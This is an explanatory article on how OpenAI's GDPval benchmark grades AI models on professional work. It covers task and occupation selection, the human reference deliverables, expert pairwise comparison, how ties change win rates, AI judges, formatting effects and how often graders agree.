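# GDPval and expert pairwise comparison as a way to grade AI on professional work

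## What is GDPval, and why does it ask professionals to compare work?

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, tests how well AI models do professional work. It consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Each task calls for a deliverable, such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a slide deck. An AI model and a human professional each produce one. An expert grader, who is another professional from the same occupation, then judges which is better or calls a tie, without knowing who made which. This method is called pairwise comparison. The published results are based on 220 public tasks, five per occupation, which OpenAI calls the gold subset.

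### A stage plot for a touring band

One of the public tasks is for an audio technician. A touring band needs a stage plot, a diagram its management can send ahead so that the crew at each venue knows where everything goes. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, includes the full request.

The band has five members. The two main singers wear in-ear monitors, so each vocal microphone's signal has to split on stage, with one branch going to the singer's ears and the other to the main mixing desk. They also want to hear their voices through the floor loudspeakers in front of them, called wedges. The drummer sings too but has no in-ear monitor, and needs a wedge diagonally in front, at about ten o'clock, that carries both singers' voices. The guitarist wants to hear the guitar through a wedge. The bassist doesn't sing but likes to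 have a microphone for banter, and also brings an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each of which needs a DI box (an adapter that connects an instrument to the sound system). All of this has to fit in a one-page landscape PDF, with icons for the equipment, labels on the microphones and wedges, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs side by side at the top.

An expert grader on this task would receive the request, any reference files (Artificial Analysis shows none here), and at least two unlabelled stage plots, one from a human technician and one from a model. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test in *GDPval*, had graders rank the deliverables and justify their choices in writing.

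Parts of the job have right answers. The wedges must be numbered counterclockwise from stage right, which is the left side of the page when the front of the stage is at the bottom, so the bassist's wedge comes first. Other parts are open, including some technical ones. The guitarist's wedge needs a signal from the guitar, but the request leaves additional instrument microphones to the venue, so one competent technician might give the guitar a numbered input and another might not. A stagehand who has never met the band should also be able to read the page in a hurry, which depends on spacing, icons and labels together. If OpenAI had used one finished plot as the answer key, a quite different plot might still have served the crew just as well, or better.

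### What OpenAI wanted to find out

Tejal Patwardhan, Rachel Dias and 17 colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval from tasks that experienced professionals wrote based on their own work. A revised version of the GDPval paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The test is named after gross domestic product (GDP) because its occupations come from the sectors that contribute most to GDP, but it does not measure or forecast GDP.

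Economists usually study AI's effect on work through adoption rates, usage patterns and growth statistics. Patwardhan and colleagues call these lagging indicators. Electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because rules, habits and procedures had to change first. The statistics showed little for most of that time. Directly testing what models can produce could give an earlier signal.

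Older AI tests were a poor fit for that purpose. OpenAI's launch post, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), presents GDPval as the next step after exam-style question sets such as MMLU, bug-fixing tests such as SWE-Bench, and SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance software projects with real payouts. Exam questions are unlike most people's daily work, and the software tests cover only one field. In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), Patwardhan made a larger claim, saying that OpenAI finally had a way to measure how its models perform "in the real world". That claim is generous, because a model in GDPval gets one attempt at a fully specified task and has no client to question. Still, the tasks are much closer to office work than exam questions are, and the early results drew attention. The best model matched or beat the human professional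 in 47.6% of comparisons in 2025, and in roughly 74% by the time of Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 poster for *GDPval*.

To see whether capability on GDPval precedes use, OpenAI has since looked for a link between the two among its own business customers. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, examined how businesses used the company's most capable reasoning models around three releases. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), it found that departments where the model GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to shift their usage towards such models faster. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34.

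The positive correlation fits the idea behind the test, but the evidence is weak. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation between departments. There are only 19 departments, and if they are treated as equal, independent observations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, which includes zero. Mokski and Sarkar also wrote that benchmarks leave out some of what drives usage.

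### Ways to grade open-ended work

The cheapest and most repeatable way to grade work is to check it against a known answer. Every problem in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, has a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, so a program can grade it. Software tests can also grade work that has many correct forms. For example, EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office workflows, scores an AI agent by the final state of a set of databases. Both methods require designers to define success in advance and in a form that a program can check, so they can't grade most of the stage plot.

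A grader can instead give each piece of work an absolute mark, say from 1 to 5. This requires no second deliverable, and the grader can mark work as poor even when nothing better is available. But graders have to agree on what a 4 means, and marks tend to cluster. Patwardhan and colleagues used such a scale when they asked experts to rate the quality of the tasks themselves, and half of the gold subset scored between 4.3 and 4.7. Those tasks had already been through several rounds of review, so the high marks are unsurprising. Still, it is hard to tell two good items apart on a scale that puts half of them within 0.4 of a point.

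A rubric is a list of criteria, written in advance, each of which a deliverable meets or fails. For the stage plot, one criterion might be that both vocal microphones have a split. Rubrics give graders less to disagree about and show where the work fell short, but they cover only what their writers thought of. For example, a deliverable in the legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, can meet every criterion and still contain a material hallucination, meaning a significant invention by the model. Artificial Analysis and Harvey now also check every deliverable in the benchmark against the source documents, and they give such work no credit.

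Pairwise comparison uses neither the scale nor the list. The grader only has to decide which of two deliverables is better, or that they tie, and the designers do not have to foresee every good way of doing the job. But each verdict depends on what the deliverable is compared with, so a mediocre stage plot beats a bad one and loses to a good one. A single verdict also does not show how much better the winner is.

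One can also ask whether the person who ordered the work would accept it. FrontierCode, a programming benchmark from the software company Cognition, tests whether the maintainer of a real open-source project would merge the AI's change. Acceptance is close to what employers and clients care about, but clients differ in what they accept, and a simple yes doesn't distinguish barely passable work from superb work.

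GDPval combines these methods to a degree. Task writers also produced rubrics, which OpenAI says made the grading more consistent. But experts still grade by comparison, judging the model's deliverable "better" than, "as good as" or "worse than" the human one.

### Where quality is partly taste

Suppose two sound engineers mark the same two stage plots out of ten. The strict one gives them 5 and 6, and the lenient one gives them 8 and 9. Both engineers rate the second plot higher, although their marks differ by three points. When graders only choose the better piece of work, their strictness doesn't affect the result, so they don't need to agree on a scale first.

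Comparison also lets graders weigh qualities that are hard to write down. Patwardhan and colleagues report that their graders often considered structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance in addition to correctness. One example on their poster is a task for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, who must turn a document of written steps and another of screenshots into a guide for booking the club's guest accommodation. The guide should be easy to follow and "professionally branded". Nobody could list in advance every layout that fits that description, but a working concierge can compare two guides and tell which one to hand to a new colleague.

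Patwardhan and colleagues, with a model's help, sorted the graders' written reasons into types of failure for four leading models of 2025. Factual errors were rare and about equally common for all four, at 2.2% to 3.4% of samples, so an answer key that covered only the facts would have made the models look nearly alike. They differed far more in omissions and formatting. GPT-5 left out a requested deliverable in 1.4% of samples and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 7.8%. Broken formatting ranged from 2.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to 8.2% for xAI's Grok 4.

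However, those figures count only what graders wrote down, so they leave out errors that nobody noticed. The method's openness is a weakness here, because a grader who likes the layout of a spreadsheet and never checks its total can prefer it to a plainer one that is correct.

### Better, but good enough?

A comparison shows which deliverable is better, but not whether either is good enough to use. If both stage plots omit the drummer's microphone, the grader can still prefer one, but a crew that follows either plot will be missing a microphone.

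The gap matters for losses as well as wins, because a loss in GDPval is weak evidence that the model's work was unusable. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version and asked other experts to rate them. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert thought the model's version was better. Nearly half were "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but weaker than the human version.

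The exercise covered only GPT-5's losses, so there is no figure for how many of its winning deliverables were fit for use. A deliverable could win because the human's was poor. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis did not allow for the human deliverable itself being undesirable.

### Experts or AI judges

Each expert comparison takes more than an hour on average, and the grader must have years of experience in the occupation. A cheaper alternative is an AI judge, a language model that grades the work of other models.

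OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval on top of GPT-5. It receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric, and predicts which deliverable an expert would prefer. It agrees with experts 66% of the time, while experts agree with one another 71% of the time. OpenAI offers it to outside researchers as an experimental service but still recommends human experts. The grader cannot reliably handle some tasks, such as those that require internet access, and because it is built on GPT-5, it may favour work by GPT-5 and related models.

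For its GDPval-AA ranking, Artificial Analysis runs models on OpenAI's public tasks and has AI judges, rather than human graders, compare the deliverables. This makes it practical to keep up with new releases, because no one has to repeatedly recruit professionals from 44 occupations. The ranking already includes models from November 2026, some of them at more than one effort setting.

The choice is therefore between reliability and scale. Experts apply the standards of their own trade, but their time limits how many models and tasks a study can cover. AI judges remove most of that limit, but they may consistently prefer a certain style or family of models. More verdicts from the same AI judge would repeat that bias, whereas more expert verdicts help cancel out errors when individual experts err in different directions.

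## Where do the tasks and the human reference work come from?

To choose GDPval's tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started with every sector that contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. These nine sectors together make up about 76% of GDP. Within each sector, they ranked occupations by total pay (number of workers times average salary) and took the top five that were mainly digital. Retail trade has only four, so the total is 44 occupations.

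| Sector | Share of US GDP | Combined yearly pay of the chosen occupations | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | $62 billion | Real estate brokers, concierges |
| Government | 11.3% | $118 billion | Compliance officers, social workers |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199 billion | Mechanical engineers, purchasing agents |
| Professional services | 8.1% | $741 billion | Software developers, lawyers |
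| Health care | 7.6% | $586 billion | Registered nurses, medical secretaries |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | $407 billion | Financial managers, customer service representatives |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | $583 billion | General and operations managers, pharmacists |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | $259 billion | Sales managers, order clerks |
| Information | 5.4% | $36 billion | Editors, audio and video technicians |

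GDPval assigns each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it and counts the occupation's entire national payroll there. Some placements look odd as a result. General and operations managers work in every kind of company, but they appear under retail trade, where they account for $477 billion of the $583 billion counted.

Because occupations are ranked separately in each sector, the total pay needed to qualify varies widely. Concierges qualified with $1.8 billion, the smallest total of any occupation in the test. In professional services, the fifth and last place went to project management specialists with $109 billion, so an occupation there with fifty times the concierges' total pay would not have qualified.

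### What counts as digital

To decide which occupations were mainly digital, Patwardhan and colleagues used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It lists the tasks in each job, with survey ratings of how relevant, important and frequent each task is. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label every task as either primarily digital or knowledge work, or primarily manual or physical work.

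Each task's weight was calculated from its ratings for frequency, importance and relevance. For example, if a task scores 5 out of 7 for frequency, 4 out of 5 for importance and 80 out of 100 for relevance, the average of the three fractions is about 0.77. The task's weight is that score divided by the sum of the scores for all of the occupation's tasks. An occupation qualified if its digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total weight, a threshold that OpenAI describes as a starting point for the first version.

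A single task label can decide whether an occupation is included in GDPval, as it did for counter and rental clerks. O*NET lists 16 tasks for them. GPT-4o labelled ten as digital, and these carry 63.9% of the weight. One of the ten is advising customers on the use and care of merchandise. GPT-4o did not label greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as digital, though that sounds like much the same conversation. If it had treated the advice the same way, the digital share would have dropped to 57.3% and the clerks would not be in GDPval.

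The percentage is also easy to misread as a share of working time. The clerks' 16 task weights all lie between 4.8% and 7.0%, so a task they do all day counts for little more than one they do occasionally. The "digital" label also covers a lot of work that involves no computer, because it only had to separate knowledge work from manual work. Registered nurses, for example, score 81% and police supervisors 76%.

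Patwardhan and colleagues checked their measure against a framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, which scores occupations on how cognitive, routine or manual their work is. Occupations with more digital tasks scored higher on non-routine cognitive work and lower on manual work. This supports using the measure to roughly sort occupations across the labour market, but it can't settle borderline cases like the clerks.

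### From past work to a test task

OpenAI recruited professionals through LinkedIn postings and direct outreach. Applicants needed at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of them. The accepted experts had 14 years of experience on average and lived mostly in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Their former employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing, Massachusetts General Hospital and the National Park Service. Every occupation had at least five experts.

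Each expert turned work from their own career into a request, any reference files needed to carry it out, and a finished deliverable, which became the human reference. According to OpenAI, the deliverable could be actual work or a similar piece made for the purpose, so some of the human references are reconstructions. Experts were told to leave out personal and confidential information, and when reviewers found some, the task writers replaced it with realistic fictional details.

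New writers first completed a practice task under an experienced reviewer. OpenAI's models then screened each submission and flagged tasks that didn't fit the occupation, weren't done mainly on a computer, lacked files or looked like they would take only five minutes. Writers could ignore these flags.

Each task then went through three stages of human review. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements. Then a reviewer from the same occupation considered whether the task was typical of the job and whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided. Finally, another expert worked with the writer to revise the task until it met the standard. Each task had at least three human reviews, and five on average.

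The reviews should have caught most requests that were impossible, confusing or unlike the job. But they were less independent than five reviews might suggest, because most reviewers came from the same pool as the task writers, and OpenAI promoted them for writing tasks that its researchers considered good. Experts rated individual tasks in the gold subset 4.5 out of 5 on average for representativeness, but a set of typical tasks can still leave out most of a job.

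### How long the tasks take and what they are worth

The typical task is a substantial piece of work, and a few very long tasks raise the averages. Patwardhan and colleagues published statistics for both sets.

| | Gold subset (220 tasks) | Full set (1,320 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a professional, median | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Time, mean | 9.49 hours | 8.63 hours |
| Time, longest task | 100 hours | 605 hours |
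| Dollar value, median | $175 | $147 |
| Dollar value, mean | $398 | $391 |
| Dollar value, highest | $4,114 | $32,029 |
| Difficulty from 1 to 5, mean | 3.32 | 3.20 |
| Rated well specified | 89.1% | 89.3% |

About two-thirds of the tasks come with at least one reference file. The median gold task has one reference file and requires one output file. Patwardhan and colleagues report a maximum of 17 reference files for a gold task in one place and 38 in another.

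A bigger inconsistency is in how long the tasks take. The average gold task takes a professional 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) in the paper's cost analysis, but 9.49 hours, or 41% longer, in its summary of the gold subset. The figures also imply different hourly rates, about $54 in the cost analysis and $42 in the summary, so they probably come from different sets of estimates. The cost analysis may use the task writer's own figure, as corrected by reviewers, while the summary averages several experts' estimates. Both averages are the same in the first version of the paper and the ICLR version. The median of 5 hours is a better guide to the typical task than either average.

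All of these times are estimates from memory or judgment. Nobody timed the original work, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have guessed too high or too low.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated each task's dollar value by multiplying its hours by the median hourly wage for the occupation. This probably understates what the work would cost a buyer. As they point out, people with 14 years of experience and a management record are likely to earn more than the median. Wages also leave out benefits, office costs and the margin that a law or accounting firm adds to its bill.

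OpenAI's pay rates support the same conclusion. The lowest-valued gold task is worth $12.59, and every gold task takes at least half an hour, so the formula values that task at about $25 an hour at most, but OpenAI paid every contributor at least $40 an hour.

### How representative the tasks are

GDPval's breadth depends on how finely one divides up work. At the coarsest level, O*NET has 41 work activities, such as getting information or working with computers, that apply across all occupations. The gold subset covers 26 of them (63%), as well as 25 of 35 skills. But with five tasks per occupation, it covers only 208 (14%) of the 1,470 specific O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count. They write that GDPval covers the majority of work activities, which is true of the broad categories but not of the specific tasks.

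An outside team reached a similar figure for the broad categories. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to map 43 AI benchmarks onto O*NET in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They found that GDPval covers 24 of 41 work activities (58.5%), more than any other benchmark in the study, and 11 of 23 job families (47.8%), tied with the GAIA benchmark.

GDPval also helps fill a gap that Wang and colleagues found in other benchmarks. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples they mapped involve management. Seven of GDPval's 44 occupations are management jobs, and they account for 35 of the 220 gold tasks. GDPval is therefore broad for an AI benchmark, even though it leaves out half of the job families.

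Every occupation has the same number of tasks (30 in the full set, five in the gold subset), whatever its size. General and operations managers earn about 16% of the $3 trillion paid to all 44 occupations, but they supply 2.3% of the tasks, the same as concierges. The five information occupations earn 1.2% of the pay and supply 11% of the tasks. A win rate that counts all tasks equally therefore gives each occupation the same weight. Estimating performance across the economy would require weighting the tasks by employment or pay, and in the gold subset that estimate would depend heavily on the five tasks from each of the largest occupations.

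The test's exclusions matter more than its weights. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical work, communication between people, proprietary software, personal data and anything that depends heavily on tacit knowledge. This may leave a fair part of a software developer's job, but it leaves mostly documents, such as care plans, for a nurse. Nurses qualified for the test because O*NET's ratings covered all their non-manual work, including conversations with patients, but the rules for tasks then excluded those conversations.

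In the abstract of the paper's first version, Patwardhan and colleagues described GDPval as a test of "real-world economically valuable tasks". They narrowed this to "knowledge-work tasks" in the ICLR abstract.

### One professional's work as the baseline

For each verdict in GDPval, a grader compares a model's deliverable with one produced by the professional who wrote the task. That professional has an advantage because they know what they meant by the request, including anything they forgot to write down. This knowledge helps only if the grader has the same unwritten expectations, as a grader from the same occupation often will.

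The recruitment also makes the human baseline stronger than average. A model that ties with people chosen from the top tenth of applicants may be doing better than the typical person in the job. Other conditions could have weakened the baseline. Contributors were contractors paid by the hour, and OpenAI occasionally offered them bonuses for working faster, subject to quality checks. Someone reconstructing an old report for a dataset may also take less care than they did when a client was waiting for it. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

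Luck also affects the scores. For the main results, each model attempted each task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the same human deliverable. If that deliverable happens to be poor, the model benefits in all nine comparisons. Much of this luck should even out over 220 tasks, but it may not over the five tasks of a single occupation, so a low or high score for, say, pharmacists could reflect a few unusually good or bad human deliverables.

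GDPval's win rates would be much easier to interpret if a second professional had also done the same tasks. That person might win less than half the time against the task's own author. If they won only 40% of comparisons, a model at 40% would already match an ordinary colleague. Without that comparison, reading a 50% win rate as parity with professionals assumes that a second professional would also win half the time.

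In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues argue that human baselines in AI testing generally need to be more rigorous and more transparent. GDPval has become more transparent, because the ICLR version adds a section on how OpenAI recruited, paid and trained its experts, although OpenAI collected no demographic information beyond region and work experience. Each task still has only one human version.

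The choice of baseline can change a model's score a lot. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, compared models' work on the same 220 tasks with two sets of expert work, one by experts working alone and one by experts using Claude. With results weighted by sector GDP and employment, the experts using Claude spent about 23% less time. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched or beat the Claude-assisted work only about half as often as it did the unassisted work.

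The exact size of that drop is uncertain because an AI judge made the comparisons. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 GLM 5.2 deliverables used to check it, and it may also have been biased toward the style of AI-assisted work. Still, a drop by half is large, and Zeinali and colleagues consider the assisted condition closer to how many professionals now work. If they are right, a human reference made without AI is easier to match than the work a client would receive today.

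## How does an expert comparison become a win rate?

In the example of the touring band's stage plot, an audio technician ranks two or more unlabelled plots, one of them by the professional who wrote the task. If the technician ranks Claude's plot first, the human's second and GPT-5's third, Claude gets a win and GPT-5 a loss. The order of the two AI plots doesn't count, because a win rate only compares each model's plot with the human's.

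Patwardhan and colleagues screened graders with a questionnaire about their occupation, paid them for training and monitored how long they took. Graders seeing a task for the first time spent an average of 109 minutes on it, about a quarter of the time a professional needs to do the average task. That is long enough to read the work closely and check some of the figures, but usually not to redo it.

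### Nine verdicts per task

A model can draw a good stage plot on one attempt and a poor one on the next, and two technicians can disagree about the same plot. The three attempts per task and three graders per attempt allow for both. The result for one model on one task might look like this (the verdicts are invented):

| | One grader | Another grader | A third grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | Win | Win | Tie |
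| Attempt B | Win | Loss | Loss |
| Attempt C | Tie | Loss | Loss |

The graders in each row all saw the same plot, so differences within a row come only from the graders. Differences between rows come partly from the model, whose first attempt here was its best. With a single attempt and a single grader, this model could have received a win, a tie or a loss on the task.

Each model receives nine verdicts on each of 220 tasks, which makes 1,980 verdicts per model and 13,860 for the seven models in the original study. The nine verdicts on a task share one request and one human deliverable, so they are not independent. With only 220 tasks, a model's score is therefore less precise than 1,980 independent verdicts would make it.

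### Three ways to count a tie

The invented model has three wins, two ties and four losses. Its win rate is 33% if only wins count and 56% if ties count too. The usual compromise is to score a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, which gives (3 + 2 × 0.5) / 9, or 44%. Patwardhan and colleagues use this scale to calculate how often graders agree, but their headline figures count both wins and ties.

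Adding half the share of ties to the half-credit score gives the figure for wins or ties, and subtracting it gives the figure for clear wins. The gap between those two figures is therefore the full share of ties. In the example, ties make up 22% of verdicts, so the same work can appear well above or well below 50%, depending on which figure is used.

How ties are counted also affects which score means parity. Two equally good workers would each have a half-credit score of 50%, but if a fifth of their comparisons were ties, each would win or tie 60% of the time. A model can therefore score above 50% on wins or ties while losing more often than it wins, as the invented model does.

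The appendix to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives the scores of three models in three forms. The last column below is the difference between the first two.

| | Wins or ties | Clear wins | "No ties" | Share of ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 67.6% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 61.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% | 3.3% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, the share of wins or ties rose by 32 points, but the share of clear wins rose by only 14. Much of the gain came from losses becoming ties, which is still progress because a tie means the grader thought the model's work was as good as the professional's. GPT-5.2 Pro leads GPT-5.2 Thinking by three points on wins or ties and by ten on clear wins.

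OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the "no ties" column. Dividing wins by wins plus losses would give GPT-5.2 Thinking about 63%, which doesn't match the column. The figures fit better if graders had to pick a winner and split what would have been ties almost evenly, which would put the column close to the half-credit score. GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than the human references on any of these measures, since it won 49.8% of comparisons and lost 29.1%, but someone who saw only the 49.8% might conclude that it fell just short.

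"Win rate" can mean the share of clear wins alone or of wins and ties together. In their cost analysis, Patwardhan and colleagues define it as how often graders rate the model's deliverable better than the human one, and they report 39.0% for GPT-5. That is much closer to the 38.8% OpenAI later reported for wins and ties than to the 35.5% for clear wins, so they probably counted ties despite their definition.

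Headlines often omit whether ties are counted. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), a table gives the model 84.9% for "wins or ties", but the text gives only "scores 84.9%". The research group Epoch AI also publishes GDPval results, and its default chart shows the win rate without ties. An apparent gap between models in these two sources may therefore come entirely from ties. Scores that treat ties differently can be compared only if the share of ties is known and the scores are converted to the same measure.

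### What the graders rewarded

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, stood out for document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5's particular strength is less clear. At launch, OpenAI described it as accuracy, such as finding specialist knowledge. The first version of the paper by Patwardhan and colleagues also described it as accuracy, but included following instructions. The ICLR version mentions only following instructions, such as delivering the right file format and all the requested sections.

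The types of failure in the graders' written reasons allow a rough check. Failures to follow instructions have four subtypes and formatting errors have two, while factual errors are a single category. Adding up the subtypes gives the following shares of all samples:

| | Not following instructions | Formatting errors | Factual errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 8.5% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 14.8% |
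| GPT-5 | 10.0% | 5.9% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 6.0% | 3.4% | 32.9% |
| Grok 4 | 22.6% | 9.0% | 3.2% | 34.8% |

In the first version of the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mostly because they did not follow instructions, whereas GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. The later figures don't support that contrast, because GPT-5 also failed more often on instructions than on formatting. The ICLR text no longer includes the claim. In their 2026 poster, Patwardhan and colleagues write only that GPT-5's losses are "more concentrated" in formatting. The figures support this weaker claim, since formatting makes up 32% of GPT-5's labelled failures, compared with 18% to 26% for the other three models.

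Claude had fewer instruction failures than GPT-5 in total and was less likely to leave out required content (3.8% of samples, against 5.4%). GPT-5 was the least likely to leave out a whole deliverable. It also had the fewest factual errors, though its lead over Claude was only half a percentage point.

This table omits most losses. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, but only 18% of its samples have one of these labels. Patwardhan and colleagues left the label blank when a grader's reason was unclear, and a professional can also win without the model making a definite mistake, for example by giving more useful detail. The table is therefore better evidence of the models' visible faults than of why experts usually preferred the human work.

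The type of file mattered too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), which reported the figures from a chart in the paper without specifying how it treated ties, the two leading models had these win rates:

| | Plain text | Excel spreadsheets | Other formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 36% | 49% |

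Claude also reached 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint slides. The Decoder suggests that graders favor neat formatting even when the content is no better, and that plain text lacks this advantage. Another possible reason, according to Patwardhan and colleagues, is that text deliverables come from different occupations and kinds of task. An editor's article may be harder to match than a clerk's spreadsheet.

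Comparing the two models within a file type avoids this problem, because both did the same tasks. Claude was nine points ahead on spreadsheets and eight points behind on plain text. Differences in task difficulty alone can't explain that reversal. Claude did something better when it had to produce a formatted file. It may have used a better layout, produced fewer broken files or chosen better content for the spreadsheet.

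### What happened when GPT-5 checked its formatting

Many of GPT-5's faults were easy to see. More than half of its PDFs contained black squares where characters should have been. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt instructing the model to convert every page or slide into an image, look for text that was cut off, overlapping or hard to read, and fix any problems before checking again. They also banned a special hyphen that some computers display badly and recommended fonts that are available everywhere.

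The black squares disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the share of runs in which the model looked at its own pages rose from 15% to 97%. GPT-5's win rate rose by about five percentage points. GPT-5 tied so rarely that how ties are counted makes little difference here. Having the model look at its own pages helped nearly as much as extra reasoning effort, which raised GPT-5's score by 6.1 points at most.

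But the prompt did more than improve the appearance of the pages. It had the model list the requested deliverables and match each one to its own work, which could also catch a missing section, and it told the model to cut unnecessary words. In the same experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues let the model fetch material from the internet and had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. They credit the five points to prompting, but even then, appearance can't explain the whole gain.

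### Is a preference for good layout a bias?

Avoiding some of the flaws that the prompt fixed is part of the job. A crew can't use a stage plot with black squares in place of the microphone labels, however good the plan is. Nor can a client use a chart that runs off the slide or a contract in a font their computer can't display. An employer would send such work back, so graders who marked it down were judging quality by the standards of their occupation.

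Layout also matters in work without such defects. The concierge guide had to be easy to follow, and a nurse in a hurry needs to find the right line in a care plan. If graders had ignored presentation, GDPval would have tested something narrower than professional work.

Good presentation biases a grade when it leads the grader to overrate the content. This can happen because a grader can see a crooked table in seconds but may need an hour to find a wrong formula in a spreadsheet. OpenAI quotes a grader who praised a GPT-5.2 deliverable for its "surprisingly well designed layout" and added that it still had minor errors to correct. OpenAI chose the comment for a product announcement, so it doesn't show how often graders notice such errors.

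Two additional tests would separate the effects. In the first, graders would compare two versions of a deliverable with identical content and different layouts, which would measure how much appearance affects their preferences. In the second, researchers would plant a serious error in the better-looking version and count how many graders still prefer it. The formatting prompt is only a rough substitute for the first test, and the GDPval results include no substitute for the second. The five-point gain is good evidence that graders care about presentation, and much of that care is justified, but it doesn't show how often presentation hides a mistake.

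### How graders could tell who made what

A blind comparison works only if the grader can't guess the source. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from file names but left the style and content alone, and they acknowledge that this left clues. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

When graders compare two deliverables, one such clue can reveal the source of both. Graders knew the purpose of the project, so a technician who recognised one plot as AI work could infer that a human had made the other. Graders could also become familiar with the human deliverable. Seven models made three attempts each, producing 21 outputs per task, and graders compared all of them with the same human version. Patwardhan and colleagues measured review time from the first time an expert graded a task, which implies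 that some experts graded the same task again. When they did, the plot they had already seen was probably the human one.

Graders who recognise the AI's work could be biased for or against it. A professional who worries about being replaced might look harder for mistakes, while one who is impressed that AI can do the job at all might forgive them. If graders recognised the AI's work in a fifth of comparisons, and this turned a quarter of those verdicts from wins into losses, the model's win rate would be five percentage points too low, which is as much as GPT-5 gained from the formatting prompt.

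This problem affects comparisons between two AI models less, as long as graders treat all AI work alike. But the clues differ between models, and a grader who likes or dislikes a company's product may recognise its style. Patwardhan and colleagues could have measured the problem by asking graders, after each verdict, which deliverable they thought came from an AI and how sure they were. Without those guesses, the size and direction of the effect are unknown.

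### Different tools for different models

The models also worked under different conditions. Patwardhan and colleagues used Claude, Gemini and Grok through the companies' own apps, because the apps handled files better than the programming interfaces (APIs). Claude's app had a new feature for creating and analysing files. OpenAI's models had web search and a code-execution tool with dozens of software packages already installed.

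Patwardhan and colleagues reasonably wanted to see each model at its best, but each setup had its own limits. Gemini could take audio and video files directly, GPT-5 could not take audio files, and Claude could take neither audio nor video. Grok rejected MP3 files and had trouble with ZIP archives. Claude accepted at most 20 files in a chat and read only the text of PDFs longer than 100 pages, so it would have missed any charts in them. A model's result on an audio technician's or film editor's task could therefore depend as much on which files the software accepted as on the model's ability.

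A GDPval score thus measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and files. Claude's lead in layout may come partly from the app's file feature, and a company using the same model through the API might get plainer documents. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.2 Thinking has tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 Thinking lacks, so better tools may also explain part of the jump from 38.8% to 70.9% on wins or ties.

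Repeating the test can produce a quite different win rate. The developers of Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of AI tests from the UK AI Security Institute, ran GDPval's public tasks on GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. They gave it command-line and Python tools instead of OpenAI's code tool and sent the deliverables to OpenAI's automated grader. GPT-5 scored 47.3%, with a margin of error of 6.2 points. At the same effort setting, OpenAI's leaderboard listed GPT-5 at 31.9% for clear wins and 34.6% for wins or ties.

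Ties account for less than three points of that difference, leaving at least 12 points unexplained. Both the harness and the grader had changed, with an AI judge replacing the human experts. To find out which change mattered more, someone would have to send both sets of deliverables to the same graders.

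## How far do experts agree with one another?

When two experts compare the same AI deliverable with the same human one, they agree 70.8% of the time on average. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and define the agreement between two graders' scores, H1 and H2, as 1 − |H1 − H2|. Matching verdicts therefore count as 1, a win and a loss count as 0, and a tie paired with a win or a loss counts as 0.5. They average this over every pair of graders who saw a deliverable, and then over all deliverables with at least two graders.

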